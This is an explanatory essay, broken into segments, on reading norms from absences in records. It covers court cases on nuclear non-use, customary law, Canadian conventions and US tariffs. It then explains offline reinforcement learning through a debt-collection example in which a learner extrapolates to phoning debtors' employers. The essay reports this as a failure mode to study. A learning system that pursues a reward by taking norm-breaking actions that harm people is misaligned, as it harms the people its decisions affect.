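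### From the public to the people in charge

One explanation for why presidents hold back from using nuclear weapons is that voters would punish them. Sagan and Valentino concluded from surveys of the public that opinion was unlikely to seriously constrain a president in the middle of a war. That seems fair for a war like the one they described, in which thousands of Americans have already died. It is weaker evidence about Vietnam or the Gulf War, where a nuclear strike promised smaller gains.

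But an official's norm need not come from the public. A president may also hold back because of his own convictions, or because allies, generals, cabinet colleagues or the leaders of other countries might be horrified. Even if he fears the public, his restraint depends on how he expects it to react. A president who wrongly believes that voters would never forgive him will hold back as firmly as one who is right, much as managers avoid pay cuts because of the resentment they expect. A survey from 2015 can't show what Eisenhower believed about Americans in 1953.

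We also cannot assume that officials would answer as the public does. They know more about the weapons and would bear responsibility for the deaths. This could make them more cautious, or more used to thinking of nuclear weapons as tools.

War games provide some evidence about people closer to the decision. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) uses declassified records of 26 games in which American officials and strategists played out imaginary crises. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none, and seemed less willing than the public in the survey experiments. The games are also an imperfect guide to what a president would do, because the stakes aren't real and players know that colleagues are watching. But fear of nuclear retaliation alone can't easily explain reluctance to use the weapons against opponents without them. If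 the players were candid, their stated reasons can help separate moral objections from doubts about usefulness or worries about reputation.

A government may also refrain from using nuclear weapons because it believes the law forbids it. The International Court of Justice had to decide whether decades of non-use reflected a sense of legal duty or only the lack of a reason to attack so far.

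## How do courts tell a duty to abstain from mere abstention?

International courts have long had to decide whether governments that never do something are obeying a rule. Much of the law they apply is unwritten, including *customary international law*, which can bind a state that has signed no treaty on the subject. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) sets out the test for such a rule, which exists only if states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*.

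The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, considers a practice mere usage unless states accept it as law. Governments roll out a red carpet for many visiting presidents, for example, but none of them thinks the law requires it. The Commission considers a belief about the law only an aspiration if no practice supports it.

Prohibitions are harder to establish because the practice is inaction. The Commission notes that these cases are likely to depend on whether states accept the inaction as law. So a gap in the records can show that states abstained, but not that they believed the law required it.

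### A collision on the high seas

In August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt*, which sank, killing eight Turks. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. France protested that only the country whose flag a ship flies may prosecute its crew for a collision at sea. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

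France argued in part that states had tacitly agreed to leave trials over collisions on the high seas to the flag state. It inferred this from how rarely other countries' courts had held such trials.

The judges replied in 1927 that even if such trials were rare, this would show only that states had often abstained from prosecuting. A custom would exist only if they had abstained because they were "conscious of having a duty to abstain". A government might have let a foreign officer go because it had no witnesses or wanted to avoid a quarrel with France.

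The judges also looked at a few earlier collision cases in which courts outside the flag state had tried the officers. The flag states did not appear to have objected. If they had believed that they alone had the right to try their own sailors, they would probably have protested. We would want the same kind of evidence from the water company's staff, because we would learn more from their reaction to the first open call to an employer than from years without such a call.

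France also argued that Turkey had to show a rule permitting the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Court sided with Turkey, holding that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". Under this approach, states remain free to act when the record doesn't establish a prohibition.

The judges split six to six, and the president of the Court broke the tie in Turkey's favour. But Judge John Bassett Moore, one of the six dissenters, objected only to the article of the Turkish penal code that the prosecution relied on. He agreed that no rule reserved these cases for the flag state, so on that question the majority was seven to five.

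States later adopted much of the rule France had wanted. Under the Convention on the High Seas of 1958, only the flag state or the accused sailor's country may prosecute over a collision. This doesn't show that the judges were wrong in 1927, since governments can want a rule without believing it already exists.

### When does doing nothing count?

The International Law Commission accepts that inaction can count as practice, but only if it is deliberate. The state must have consciously refrained from acting in the situation at hand, and this cannot simply be assumed. The Commission's examples include declining to prosecute foreign officials and abstaining from the use of force.

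The practice must also be known to other states. When Colin Powell destroyed his staff's study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops, the decision remained secret, so it could not have contributed to custom until other governments learnt of it.

In *Third report on identification of customary international law*, Wood (2015) distinguishes refraining from tolerating. A state that declines to try a foreign minister is refraining, and this counts as practice. If another state holds such a trial and the minister's government says nothing, that government is tolerating the trial, and its silence may be evidence that it accepts the trial as lawful.

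But governments, like people, stay silent for many reasons. Wood mentions that a state may lack the capacity to act or have no direct interest in the matter. A landlocked country may never object to a neighbour's claim over fishing waters because it has no fishing boats. Under the Commission's tenth conclusion, a failure to react over time may therefore serve as evidence of acceptance only if the circumstances called for a reaction and states were in a position to react, meaning that they knew what was going on and had the time and ability to respond.

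Silence did count in a case that Wood cites. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Germany was immune in Italian courts from claims over crimes by its forces during the Second World War. The court thought it significant that almost no national court elsewhere had decided otherwise and that no state had said the law allowed such claims. Courts in several countries had faced similar claims, and governments had discussed state immunity at length while negotiating a treaty, so anyone who disagreed had had good opportunities to say so.

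Wood also warns against double counting. If fifty governments have never done something, a lawyer shouldn't use their restraint to prove both that the practice exists and that they felt bound by it. The Commission is slightly less strict and allows the same material to serve both purposes if the lawyer examines it separately for each. For instance, a court judgment that releases a foreign official is an act of restraint, and it may also state that the law required the release.

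The Commission considers a practice more likely to reflect acceptance as law if it goes against a state's clear interests or burdens it heavily. A government that frees a foreign general whom its voters badly want to see in prison is giving something up, whereas one that declines to prosecute an obscure diplomat may only be saving itself trouble. When a government gives up a lot, its restraint can't be explained by how little it had to gain from acting, though it may still be afraid of reprisals.

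How such rules begin is an old puzzle, because if a custom exists only once states believe they are bound, the first states to believe it must be mistaken. Wood answers that governments may start by thinking something *ought* to be the law, and then act accordingly until practice and belief coincide. This account seems reasonable for norms outside the law too, but it makes them hard to date, because the same restraint may begin as a policy and become a duty without any change in the record.

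The strict approach, which demands evidence of belief, may miss the most firmly accepted rules, because people rarely mention a rule that everyone takes for granted. Judges have some reason to accept that risk, since wrongly finding a prohibition takes away a freedom that states never agreed to give up. If a court fails to find a prohibition, states can still write one into a treaty, as they did for collisions at sea.

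### Fifty years without a nuclear attack

The United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. By the time the Court gave its advisory opinion in July 1996, no state had used one in war for nearly 51 years.

States that considered nuclear weapons illegal argued that this consistent non-use expressed a belief in a legal duty. States that relied on the weapons for their defence disagreed. They said that they had always reserved the right to use them in self-defence against attacks that threatened their vital security interests, and that they had not done so because the circumstances that might justify it had fortunately not arisen.

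The Court did not try to work out which explanation was more likely from the non-use itself. It observed that states were "profoundly divided" over whether the non-use reflected opinio juris, and that several of them had long followed a policy of deterrence. In these circumstances, it could not find that the necessary belief existed. This makes sense, because a government that openly plans to use a weapon in an emergency can hardly believe it has a duty never to use it. (It might be bluffing, but a bluff is poor evidence of a belief in a duty too.)

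Opponents of nuclear weapons also relied on a long series of General Assembly resolutions, beginning in 1961, that declared the use of these weapons illegal. The resolutions were more promising evidence than the gap because they recorded what governments said they believed. But many states had voted against them or abstained. The Court took the resolutions as a sign of deep concern about nuclear weapons but held that they did not establish opinio juris.

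Wood quotes a dissent in which Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen pointed out that a court still has to interpret an omission after it is proved. The disagreement in 1996 was almost entirely about interpretation, because everyone accepted that there had been no nuclear attack since Nagasaki.

The Court held, on the president's casting vote, that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether this was true in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. It based this conclusion on wider rules, such as those protecting civilians, rather than on the absence of nuclear attacks.

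A taboo could exist even though the Court found no law against using the bomb, because a president may feel horror at using it without thinking it illegal. For the same reason, surveys of the public's aversion don't show what governments believed about their legal duties.

### Three questions about an unwritten constitution

Since 1708, no British monarch has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament. No statute forbids it, but most people who know the constitution would say a monarch must not refuse. Lawyers call this kind of rule a *constitutional convention*. Courts don't enforce conventions, so conventions are closer to the tacit norms of an office than customary international law is.

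The British constitutional scholar Ivor Jennings proposed three questions for deciding whether a convention exists. What are the precedents? Did the people involved believe a rule bound them? Is there a reason for the rule? He thought a single precedent with a good reason might be enough to establish a convention, while a string of precedents without a good reason would be useless unless the people involved clearly regarded themselves as bound.

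The Supreme Court of Canada used these questions in the Patriation Reference of September 1981. At the time, only the British Parliament could change important parts of Canada's constitution, and it did so when the Canadian federal Parliament asked. Pierre Trudeau's government wanted to request many changes, including a charter of rights that would limit the provinces' powers. Eight of the ten provinces objected.

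The judges held by seven votes to two that no law required the provinces' consent, but by six to three that a convention did.

The majority listed five amendments, dating from 1930 to 1964, that had changed the provinces' powers. Every province whose powers would change had agreed each time. The majority also took into account proposals that federal governments had abandoned. In 1951, for example, the federal government dropped a plan to let provinces levy some indirect taxes after Ontario and Quebec disagreed. A list of enacted amendments would not include this plan, but it was good evidence because it showed that a government had wanted to act and stopped when it lacked consent.

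Even so, the majority said that the precedents alone were not enough. It looked for evidence of belief in statements by politicians and especially in a 1965 federal white paper, in which the government had written that Parliament would not request an amendment directly affecting federal–provincial relations without the provinces' agreement. The reason for the rule was federalism, which would mean little if the federal Parliament could have the provinces' powers reduced whenever it liked.

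The three dissenters pointed to other amendments that had gone ahead without every province's agreement. The majority set these aside because they had not changed provincial powers in the same way. Both groups read the same history, but they disagreed about whether it contained exceptions because they disagreed about which amendments were comparable.

The majority declined to specify how many provinces had to agree. It said only that the convention required a substantial degree of consent and that two provinces were not enough. Trudeau went back to negotiate, and nine provinces accepted a revised plan. Quebec refused, and argued in a second case that convention gave it a veto.

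Quebec could also point to a gap in the record, since no amendment of this kind had passed over its objection and its refusals had helped stop major proposals in 1964 and 1971. The Supreme Court rejected Quebec's claim to a veto in December 1982 because Quebec had produced no evidence that the other governments had ever recognised one. Both this claim and the one in the earlier case had precedents, but only the earlier claim was supported by a document in which the restrained party acknowledged the rule.

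### Tariffs that no president had imposed

American judges have recently drawn a bolder conclusion from a gap in the record. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat to "regulate" imports. In 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the statute to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six of the nine US Supreme Court justices held that the statute did not authorise the tariffs.

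Chief Justice John Roberts found it "telling" that no president had used the statute to impose a tariff in its half-century. Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion, which relied on the *major questions doctrine*, under which judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept a claim to extraordinary power. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but thought that ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to show this.

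The argument from non-use had the support of all six justices, not just three. All six joined a later part of the opinion, in which Roberts called the fact that no president had found this power in the statute "strong evidence that it does not exist". They disagreed about the doctrine.

Roberts supported this with a 1941 decision about a candy maker. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition in interstate commerce, had tried to stop the firm's sales within Illinois. The Court ruled against the commission, partly because it had not claimed such a power before. The justices reasoned that an agency is normally alert to its own powers, so a long failure to assert one suggested that Congress had never granted it.

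This reasoning works only if the agency or president had a reason to use the power, and Roberts offered some evidence that presidents did. They had often used the 1977 emergency statute for other purposes, such as blocking diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone, so they knew about it. They had also imposed tariffs on products from car tyres to washing machines, so they sometimes wanted tariffs. Each time, they used other statutes, many of which require an investigation first or limit the size and duration of the tariff. A president who believed that the emergency statute allowed any tariff at any rate could have used it to avoid those restrictions.

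That is fairly good evidence, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that presidents saw little value in using the power. Those who wanted a modest tariff on tyres may have been content with a statute that plainly allowed one and seen no point in inviting a lawsuit over broader powers they didn't need. The idea had also come up before. In 2019, Trump announced that he would use the broader statute to put tariffs on Mexican goods, but he dropped the plan after reaching a deal on migration, so it wouldn't appear in a list of tariffs that presidents imposed.

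### Which record should the judges search?

Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He answered the argument from non-use by pointing to an earlier statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act, which also let presidents "regulate" imports. President Nixon had imposed a 10 per cent surcharge on many imports in 1971, and an appeals court upheld it under that act in 1975. The dissenters argued that when Congress reused the wording in 1977, it also granted the power to impose tariffs.

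Whether there is a gap therefore depends on where one looks:

| Record searched | Tariffs before 2025 |
|---|---|
| Actions under the 1977 statute | None |
| Actions under either statute that lets presidents "regulate" imports | Nixon's surcharge of 1971 |
| All actions by presidents under any statute | Many |

Roberts discounted the Nixon example for several reasons. In the part of his opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined, he noted that Nixon had originally relied on other statutes, and that the government raised the Trading with the Enemy Act only later, to defend the surcharge in court. He also noted that the surcharge lasted less than five months and averaged 4.8 per cent after exemptions. All six justices who ruled against the tariffs agreed that one cautious ruling from a specialised appeals court could not have settled the meaning of "regulate". The government replied that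 Congress had known about the ruling, which a House committee mentioned in 1977. But the same committee complained that presidents had turned the Trading with the Enemy Act into something quite different from its original purpose.

Nixon's lawyers' late change of argument matters because he may not have thought he was using the act when he imposed the surcharge. If so, his action is weak evidence of what presidents believed about the act. The episode is still evidence that somebody in government found the reading plausible and that a court agreed, which makes the later silence look less like a shared belief that the power didn't exist.

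### Does being new make something unlawful?

When Roberts used the word "telling", he was repeating a phrase from a 2010 decision, where the Court had borrowed it from an opinion Kavanaugh wrote as an appeals judge. Kavanaugh had called the lack of any precedent for a new accounting regulator perhaps the most telling sign that it was unconstitutional.

The law professor Leah Litman criticised this kind of argument in *Debunking Antinovelty* (2017). Judges had begun to treat the novelty of a federal law as a sign that it was unconstitutional, reasoning that earlier Congresses would have passed a similar law if they had thought they could. She argued that novelty is weak evidence of this. Every lawful kind of statute was new when it was first passed, and Congress may not have acted earlier for many other reasons, such as that the problem is new, the votes were missing, or an older solution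 worked well enough until recently.

Litman was writing about Congress, and her criticism applies less strongly to presidents. A bill needs a majority in two chambers and usually the president's signature, so most ideas fail regardless of anyone's views on the constitution. A president can issue an order alone, so decades without one are somewhat more informative. But Congress writes emergency powers for rare events. If judges count each year of disuse against such a power, it will look weakest when a president finally has a reason to use it.

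Defenders of the tariff decision can reply that the justices relied not only on novelty but also on the statute's wording and on Congress's habit of mentioning duties when it wants to authorise them. The default was also different from the one in the *Lotus* case. States may act unless a rule forbids it, but the government conceded that a president has no peacetime power to impose tariffs unless Congress grants it. The silent record therefore needed to prove less in the tariff case than in *Lotus*, because it only had to confirm a limit that everyone already accepted.

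These tests differ, but they all require independent evidence that people believed in the rule and a real occasion on which they might have acted otherwise. A gap in the record can't provide either. The Canadian judges had better evidence of belief in the government's own white paper, whereas the American justices mostly inferred it from the presidents' choice of other statutes. A judge examining the water company would want a memo or testimony that staff must not call employers, and would look only at the 400 cases in which staff could have called an employer.

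## What does a reward-maximising learner make of a gap?

A *reward-maximising learner* is a program that seeks the decision rule with the highest expected total of a given numerical measure. It has only the record and the measure, so unlike a judge, it cannot ask for memos or question witnesses when the record has a gap.

To learn from the water company's log, the program needs a value for calling a debtor's employer, or a rule for leaving that action out. Depending on the design, it could value the call at about 117 euros, 57 euros, or zero. None of these figures comes from an actual call, because nobody made one.

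### How a program learns from old decisions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines a *policy* as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by trying it out and observing the results, but in offline reinforcement learning it has only other people's past decisions to learn from.

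Many of these programs learn a *value function*, written Q. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. For the water company, s might be an employed customer who is two months behind, and a might be sending a reminder. A program with a good estimate of Q can choose the action with the highest value.

To estimate Q, the program starts with arbitrary figures and goes through the log many times. Each entry supplies a situation s, an action a, a reward r and the next situation s′. The program moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target:

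target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the money the action brought in immediately, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later money count for less. The last part is the highest current estimate among all the actions a′ available in the next situation, so the target assumes that the program will take the best action next time.

Suppose a customer ignores a reminder in March and is still in arrears in April. If the best action in April is to restrict her water, which brings in 90 euros, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the March reminder is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 euros. Restricting her water in March would bring in 90 euros, so the program would do that instead of sending the reminder.

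The program learns only from the actions a in the log, but the maximum covers every action a′ on the designers' list, including those that nobody took. If telling the employer is on the list with an estimated value of 117 euros, the March reminder is worth 0.9 × 117, or about 105 euros. This made-up value for an unrecorded action changes the order of two recorded ones by putting the reminder above restricting her water in March. Telling the employer straight away would rank higher still, at 117 euros.

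The company could leave the call off the list, but only if somebody realised that it didn't belong there.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose ten actions are missing from the log and each is really worth 80 euros, while restricting the water is worth 90. The program's estimate for each missing action is equally likely to be 20 euros too high or 20 euros too low. These errors average out to zero, but the program picks the action with the highest estimate. The chance that at least one of the ten is estimated at 100 euros is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9 per cent, so the program will almost certainly choose an 80-euro action over a 90-euro one.

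Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the underlying mistake *extrapolation error*. The program gives unrealistic values to combinations of situation and action that the data do not contain. These values can be too high or too low, but because the program takes the maximum over actions, it persistently overestimates.

If the program could experiment, it would take the action it had valued at 100 euros, receive 80 and lower its estimate. Overestimates can be useful in that case, because they lead the program to try new actions. A program that learns only from a fixed record never receives the result that would correct its estimate.

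Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. They trained a standard learning program on three different records of another program's actions. Each time, it did worse than the program that had produced the record. In one test, both programs learned from the same data at the same time and differed only in which one chose the actions.

Another test used only data from an expert hopper, which makes it the closest of the three to a log kept by competent staff. The new program soon chose actions that the expert did not take, its value estimates grew uncontrollably, and it failed to learn the task. In some examples in *Offline reinforcement learning* (Kumar and Singh, 2021), the program's estimates reached about 10 billion although its true returns were negative.

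### The gap as an opportunity

A simple extrapolation produces the figure of 117 euros for telling the employer. Give each recorded action a score for the pressure it puts on a debtor: 1 for a reminder, 2 for an instalment plan and 3 for restricting the water. The straight line that best fits the average recoveries of 40, 70 and 90 euros is

recovery = 16.7 + 25 × pressure

If telling the employer scores 4, the line predicts 116.7 euros. This is more than 90, so the program would recommend the call in all 400 cases where the company knows the employer.

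Changing the formula doesn't help much. Weighting each action by its number of cases gives a prediction of 113 euros, and a curve through all three points gives 100. All these methods treat telling an employer as the next step up from restricting the water. The three recorded averages don't reflect the risk that the debtor loses her job over the call.

A norm can create this trap. If staff press debtors harder and harder until they reach the limit of what they find decent, the log will show recoveries rising up to that limit, and the program will extend the trend beyond it. The same could happen with a shop that has sold snow shovels at 13, 14 and 15 dollars and earned more at each higher price, but has never charged 20 after a storm.

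Rawat tested an unprotected learner on a pricing problem. A simulated shop has 30 perishable items to sell over 20 periods and chooses a price from 1 to 10 dollars each period. Demand moves between four levels, and every unsold item costs the shop 2 dollars at the end. A simulated manager with sensible but imperfect habits produced a record of 500 selling seasons. The unprotected learner, which used the update described above, earned 24.7 per cent of the best possible return, while a learner that just imitated the manager earned 96.8 per cent.

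The manager was already close to the best policy, so imitation was hard to beat. Rawat also left out a common stabilising technique to make the overestimation easier to see. Even so, more varied data didn't fix the unprotected program, which earned between 17 and 27 per cent however randomly the manager set prices.

### The gap as uncertainty

Researchers' usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering value estimates more when they are based on less data. In the simplest version, the program subtracts a penalty from each estimate and chooses the action with the highest result. If the penalty for an unrecorded call is 60 euros, its estimated value drops from 117 to 57. The estimate for restricting the water is based on thousands of cases, so it stays close to 90 and the program chooses that action instead.

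*Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, builds the markdown into the training. In one common version, the program looks for the Q that makes the following sum as small as possible, averaged over the situations in the record:

α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − mean Q of recorded actions] + ½ × mean of (Q(s, a) − target)²

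Each part has a different effect:

- **½ × mean of (Q(s, a) − target)²** keeps the estimates for recorded actions close to the targets from the ordinary update.
- **log Σ exp Q(s, a)** adds up all the possible actions, recorded or not. The result is close to the highest Q among them, so making it smaller mostly pushes down the highest estimates.
- **Mean Q of recorded actions** has a minus sign in front, so making the sum smaller pushes these values up. Actions that people took often get the biggest push.
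- **α** (alpha) sets how strongly the two parts in the square brackets count.

Measured in tens of euros, the water company's values are 4, 7, 9 and 11.7. With these values, about 93 per cent of the downward push falls on telling the employer and 6 per cent on restricting the water. The upward push is split according to the log, with 69 per cent going to restrictions, 25 per cent to instalment plans, 6 per cent to reminders and none to telling the employer.

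Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the program is very unlikely to overestimate how well its policy will do. This version of the method doesn't guarantee the same for each individual action. For simplicity, the proof also assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the record, which isn't true when the gap is complete.

Rawat gives an example of a complete gap. An owner must decide whether to keep or replace an engine, which has either low or high mileage. The log has no entries for replacing a high-mileage engine, which is the right choice, and forty for each of the other three combinations. The true value of that choice is 4.31, but the unprotected program puts it at 0 and conservative Q-learning puts it at −2.78. Neither figure measures the value of a new engine. Without a small technical setting that limits it, the conservative method would have kept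 lowering its figure forever.

So pessimism can make the learner avoid a good option as easily as a bad one. Rawat cites a proof that if the best policy relies on actions missing from the record, no algorithm can be guaranteed to do better than the people who made it.

In the pricing simulation, conservative Q-learning earned 92.6 per cent of the best possible return, far more than the unprotected program but slightly less than plain imitation. It also needed careful tuning. Rawat tried values of α from 0.1 to 5 and found that the larger ones made the program copy the manager's usual price in most situations.

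### What happens when the company learns more?

The penalty on telling an employer depends only on how little data there is. If the log also had no cases of staff phoning a debtor to ask how she was, the program could penalise that option just as heavily, even though nobody would be ashamed of it.

A simulator or a small trial could provide more information and reduce the penalty on the call to 5 euros. The call's value would then be 112 euros, and the program would rank it first again. The program had avoided the call because it lacked information, not because of the norm.

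It might not take much information. In one standard version of pessimism that Rawat describes, the penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded cases. If it were 60 euros after one call, it would be about 24 after six. If those six calls brought in 117 euros on average, their value after the penalty would be about 92 euros, which is still higher than the value of restricting the water.

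The company wouldn't need to run a trial. One clerk who ignored the norm and called six employers would have the same effect on the program, because the log would record only the money, even if her colleagues were appalled.

### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

Pessimism can nevertheless keep a program out of trouble surprisingly well. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the true rewards in the training data with zeros, random numbers, or the same rewards with the sign reversed, so that success counted as failure. In all, they trained about 16,000 programs on dozens of datasets, mostly of simulated robots moving about or handling objects.

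With the hopping robot, one strongly pessimistic method trained with wrong rewards often did better than the policy that had produced the data. The robot also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged it to.

The way the data were collected explains this. Recording stopped whenever the robot fell, so the longest recordings came from robots that hopped well. A pessimistic program gives a low value to anything that leads out of the recorded situations, including a fall. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data over the long run a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic program behaves almost as if it had an explicit rule against leaving the data's support.

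This produces good behaviour only if the data have what they call a *positive bias*. Roughly, policies that stay within the record and score well on the wrong reward must also do well on the true one. Recordings of a running robot called HalfCheetah didn't meet this condition, because they were all the same length whether the robot ran well or badly. Programs trained on these recordings with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policies that produced the data.

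Learners also had trouble with data from a mixture of good and bad policies, because they could stay within the record in many ways, some of them poor. Conservative Q-learning was less reliable under wrong rewards than the more strictly pessimistic methods.

The researchers also removed every recorded step that broke a safety limit and trained an ordinary pessimistic program on the rest. On most tasks, it did about as well as methods designed for safety. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

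This is encouraging for the water company. If somebody accidentally replaced every recovery in the log with zero, the recorded actions would all be worth about nothing, and calling an employer would be worth −60 euros after the penalty. The program would therefore not call employers, and the norm would hold even though nobody had written it down.

But the program would also preserve everything else in the record. If the staff had regularly cut off water to families with babies, the data would cover that action, and pessimism would give the program no reason to avoid it. Li and colleagues warn that data can be biased against what users want, in which case even the correct reward would not lead to the right behaviour.

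The protection also depends on people almost never having broken the norm. A few recorded calls to employers would bring such calls into the support. An analyst could delete those entries, much as the researchers deleted unsafe steps, but she would first have to know that the calls broke a norm and were not useful experiments.

### How far can a program move away from the record?

A company that buys such a program usually wants it to do better than the staff, so researchers have been looking for ways to make sure the program stays close to the data but doesn't just repeat old decisions.

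Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a program that chooses only among actions similar to those in the record. Rawat describes a version for short lists of options, which drops every action that is too rare compared with the most common one. If the water company set the limit at a tenth, the program would exclude telling an employer. It would also exclude sending a reminder, because there were only 566 reminders against 6,897 restrictions. Like a clerk who never weighs the forbidden option, the program excludes some actions before comparing values, but it excludes them because they are rare.

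The rule also stops working when the record is very mixed. In Rawat's pricing simulation, the program using the rule earned 92.0 per cent of the best possible return when the manager followed normal habits. When the manager chose 90 per cent of prices at random, almost every price was common enough to pass, and the program earned 25.6 per cent.

Other methods allow any action but penalise distance from what people did. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) compares two methods on nine simulated movement tasks: a standard one that moves away from the data in one step, and one that splits the move into four smaller steps.

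| Tie to the recorded actions | One step: average score | Four steps: average score |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Looser | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Loosest | 19.3 | 41.4 |

In the four-step method, the first step is tied to the recorded actions, and each later step to the policy before it. In a separate check, Choi and colleagues found that the final policy moved farther from the recorded actions than the one-step policy did.

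A learner can end up far from where it started even if each policy is fairly close to the last. For a robot, this is an improvement if the score goes up, but it could be a problem in an office. A program might move from firm letters to threats and then to telling the employer, and end up doing something that no member of staff would have done.

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also try to correct excessive pessimism. Their method looks several steps ahead along the recorded sequences of decisions, which keeps its value estimates closer to the value of the recorded behaviour. They report that it performs at least as well as that behaviour, but they measure performance by reward, so a policy that recovered more money by shaming debtors would also meet this standard.

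### A test on real patients' records

Medical records allow a test on real decisions, with written rules to check the results against. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) uses about 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit, the doctor chose one of 13 options, such as changing nothing, raising a dose or adding a particular type of drug. The paper also checks the results against four safety rules, including one against adding sulphonylureas, a type of diabetes drug, for patients over 70.

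| Who chose the treatment | Same choice as the doctor | Compliance with the over-70s rule | Lowest compliance with any of the four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Unprotected program | 1.5% | 93.1% | 88.1% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 62.5% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Conservative Q-learning with rebalanced data | 41.3% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

The unprotected program's choices almost never matched the doctors', and it broke the rules more often than they did. Conservative Q-learning stayed much closer to the doctors' choices and followed the rules about as well as they did, although its training objective did not include the rules.

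The last row shows the results after the researchers made the conservative program less cautious. They had good reason to do this, because doctors had changed nothing at about half the visits where a patient's blood sugar was above the target, possibly for lack of time or expertise. The most common option accounted for 64 per cent of visits and the rarest for 0.01 per cent. The researchers rebalanced the data so that all 13 options appeared equally often, which made the rarest about 776 times as common as before.

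The new program recommended stronger treatment at 76 per cent of the visits with high blood sugar, compared with 40 per cent for the doctors. It also had the best estimated health results of all the programs. But nobody treated patients this way. The estimates came from old records and varied a lot depending on how the data were divided. Compliance with the over-70s rule fell to the unprotected program's level.

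Doctors may have avoided a treatment out of inertia or because they thought it was wrong for the patient. Rebalancing makes the rare choice more common in either case. Nambiar and colleagues could count violations and block the forbidden treatments because the guidelines listed those treatments, but the water company has no such list for a tacit norm.

Some companies avoid extrapolation error by letting the program experiment. Rawat describes a five-week trial in which a learning program set prices for about 5,000 products on Walmart's website. The program learned from live sales and raised revenue per product. Experimenting corrects mistakes about money, but only after the program has taken the action. A similar program that tried charging 20 dollars for snow shovels after a storm would soon record how many customers paid. It would not detect their anger unless they also bought less during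 the period it measured.

### The gap as low value

Another kind of program infers what people valued from what they chose. It treats the missing calls as evidence about the staff's preferences rather than as an absence of data.

Suppose the program assumes staff choose each action with probability proportional to exp(value/20). Staff are then more likely to choose more valuable actions, but sometimes choose less valuable ones. Rawat describes a related formula for two options. Developers use it to train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

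For the three recorded actions, exp(value/20) is 7.4, 33.1 and 90.0, which adds up to 130.5. The predicted shares are therefore 5.7, 25.4 and 69.0 per cent. They match the company's log because we built the example that way. If telling the employer has value v, then in a case where it is possible,

P(call) = exp(v/20) ÷ (130.5 + exp(v/20))

A call worth 117 euros would have a probability of about 72 per cent, so we would expect about 289 calls in the 400 open cases. There were none. To find the highest value that is still reasonably compatible with this, we look for the probability that would leave all 400 cases blank 5 per cent of the time:

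(1 − P)^400 = 0.05, so P is about 0.75 per cent and v is about −0.4 euros

With 95 per cent confidence, the program would conclude that telling an employer is worth about zero or less.

Unlike the straight line, the method at least takes the staff's restraint into account. But it always assumes that people avoid an option because they don't value it, so an unacceptable option looks worthless.

The result could still be roughly right as an account of the staff's motives. If a call would bring in 117 euros and the clerks acted as if it were worth nothing, then breaking the norm must feel at least as bad to them as losing 117 euros. The mistake is to treat the result as the amount of money a call would recover. The longer the staff obey the norm, the less a call appears to be worth. With 4,000 blank cases instead of 400, the upper limit would drop to about −46 euros, although a phone call would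 hardly cost the company that much.

A program that treats an unacceptable action as merely worthless may choose it when the other options get worse. Suppose a customer has moved away and has no money for an instalment plan, so each usual action would cost the company 5 euros and recover nothing. A program that assigns a value of −0.4 euros to calling her employer would now rank that action first, whereas the staff would write off the debt. To do the same, the program would have to treat the call as forbidden regardless of its value. Some researchers have designed learners to infer such prohibitions.

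## Can a learner be built to read gaps as prohibitions?

In an example from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a program gets a higher reward for taking a shorter route, but the shortest route crosses a bridge where a lion attacks anyone who tries to pass. The program has no information about the lion, but if it observes an expert taking the longer route, it can infer that it should keep off the bridge, even though the reason is unknown.

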